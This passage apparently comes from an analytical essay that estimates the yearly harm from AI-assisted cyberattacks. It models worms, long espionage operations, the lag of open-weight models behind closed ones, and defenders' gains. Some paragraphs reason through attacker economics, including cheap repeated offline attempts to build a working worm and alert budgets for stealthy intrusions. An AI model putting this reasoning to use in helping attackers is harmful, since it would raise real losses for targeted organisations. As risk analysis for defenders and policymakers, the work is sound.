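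Warnings between companies may help less than the earlier model suggested, because organisations that have ignored a warning for years will probably ignore another. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic attackers still have plenty of flaws to exploit that are several years old, and had seen no rise in the use of unknown flaws by September.

### A worm

WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017, caused losses of about $4 billion and $10 billion. If a worm that costs $10 billion appears in one year out of ten, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, almost half the central case, though the other nine years would have no such loss. This estimate is very uncertain. A $4 billion worm in one year out of 20 would give an expected harm of $200 million a year, and a $50 billion worm in one year out of five would give $10 billion.

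Unreliability does not rule this out. A worm needs no judgement once it is running, so an agent can make its mistakes beforehand on the attacker's own machines, where failures raise no alerts. Suppose each attempt to build a working worm costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success. Then 300 attempts cost $300,000 and, if they are independent, have a 95% chance of producing at least one working worm. The Firefox attacks would not be enough, since they work only when somebody visits a malicious website.

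Criminals' lack of motive is a better protection. WannaCry's operators earned very little, and a criminal who can extort companies one at a time has few reasons to release something uncontrollable. A state at war might still do so, as happened with NotPetya, and someone could do so by mistake.

The hardware that the best models need would limit the spread of a worm that carried its own AI, but smaller models are catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI within a year. If that holds for hacking, by about April 2027 an ordinary gaming computer could run a model that hacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026.

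### A long, stealthy operation

Unreliability nearly rules out a long spying operation that an agent runs alone. The median for espionage in Mandiant's cases is 122 days. To have an even chance of lasting that long, an agent can raise an average of only 0.69 alerts over the whole operation. If a tenth of failures raise an alert, that allows about seven failures. An agent with a step reliability of 0.77 would reach that limit in 30 tries, so it could attempt only one step every four days.

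Spies also tend to want well-defended targets. Faisal reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each failed all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, the hardened range that the Astra models completed. Twelve failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 22%, but a spy who wants one particular ministry cannot switch to an easier target.

People can get around the agent's weakness by taking over after the break-in, as the operators of GTG-1002 apparently did. This adds little to the total in dollars, since analysts put the insured losses from SolarWinds at only $90 million. The bound does not cover the value of what spies steal.

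### How long the bound lasts

The central case depends on what attackers can do with models that nobody supervises, and those models are improving quickly. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Lyptus Research estimates it at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5.

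Open-weight models lag less in general ability than in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models in December. Hacking ability may be harder to copy, or the gap may only reflect differences in the tests and models.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-June. A lag of ten months, the longest that AISI measured in 2025, would delay the match with GPT-6.2 Astra to September. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

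Developers could lengthen the lag by removing material about cyberattacks from their models' training, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks and the released model solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker who needed to exploit five such flaws in a row would succeed 35% of the time instead of 61%.

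The cuts set Moonshot back by only roughly two weeks. Kimi K3, released in July, solved 33.3% of the tasks. Moonshot gained 57 percentage points in about three months, then lost 9.5 to the cuts. In July, Kimi had appeared much further behind American models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% in a study where top American models averaged 76.2%. The cuts also don't affect other companies' models. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash already scores 85.7%, more than the released Kimi. Attackers can presumably also train a downloaded model on some of the missing material.

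If open-weight agents reach a step reliability of 0.9 in May 2027 and attackers switch to them at once, the year would have five months at 0.77 and seven at 0.9, and the central estimate of harm for the year would double to $4.6 billion. Attackers usually take longer to change their tools, so the actual increase within the year would probably be smaller.

The central figure should therefore hold until about mid-2027. If an open-weight model completes Zero Energy for the first time before then, that would be a good reason to discard the figure. The ceiling should hold for longer because it already assumes a reliability of 0.9 for the whole year. Harm could still exceed it if agents drew many new people into ransomware or took over more of the negotiating and laundering.

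### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models, and for a while they got the best ones first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues describe this as a head start that ended when GLM-5.3 was released.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, makes the case for optimism. GLM-5.3 had been freely available for over a month without obvious disaster, so Lambert argued that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends without changing the kind of risk. Finding a flaw is only one step towards harm, and defenders were also fixing flaws faster. After "Black October", a burst of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted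 being nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming.

The calculation gives this view some support. Suppose attackers' step reliability rises to 0.9, half of all failures raise an effective alert, and every organisation contains intruders in 70 minutes. Then 27% of intrusions finish, compared with 24% in the central case, so the attackers' and defenders' improvements almost cancel out.

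This estimate depends on every organisation making those improvements. If only half do, the average is 50%, and harm roughly doubles. Attackers who choose their targets would cause even more harm, because they could concentrate on the other half.

Finding a new flaw also helps defenders less than attackers until people install the fix, as the Firefox attacks showed. A model that is better at finding flaws does not close those that organisations have left open for years, because someone still has to install the update.

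Defensive AI probably helps most against simple, high-volume attacks, where large email and cloud companies can protect many customers at once. Anterola and colleagues attribute 73% of their worldwide estimate to such attacks. They say they judged how mature these defences are rather than measuring it.

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed powerful hacking models could be kept from malicious users. On that view, how quickly ordinary organisations improve their defences matters more than who gets the next model first.
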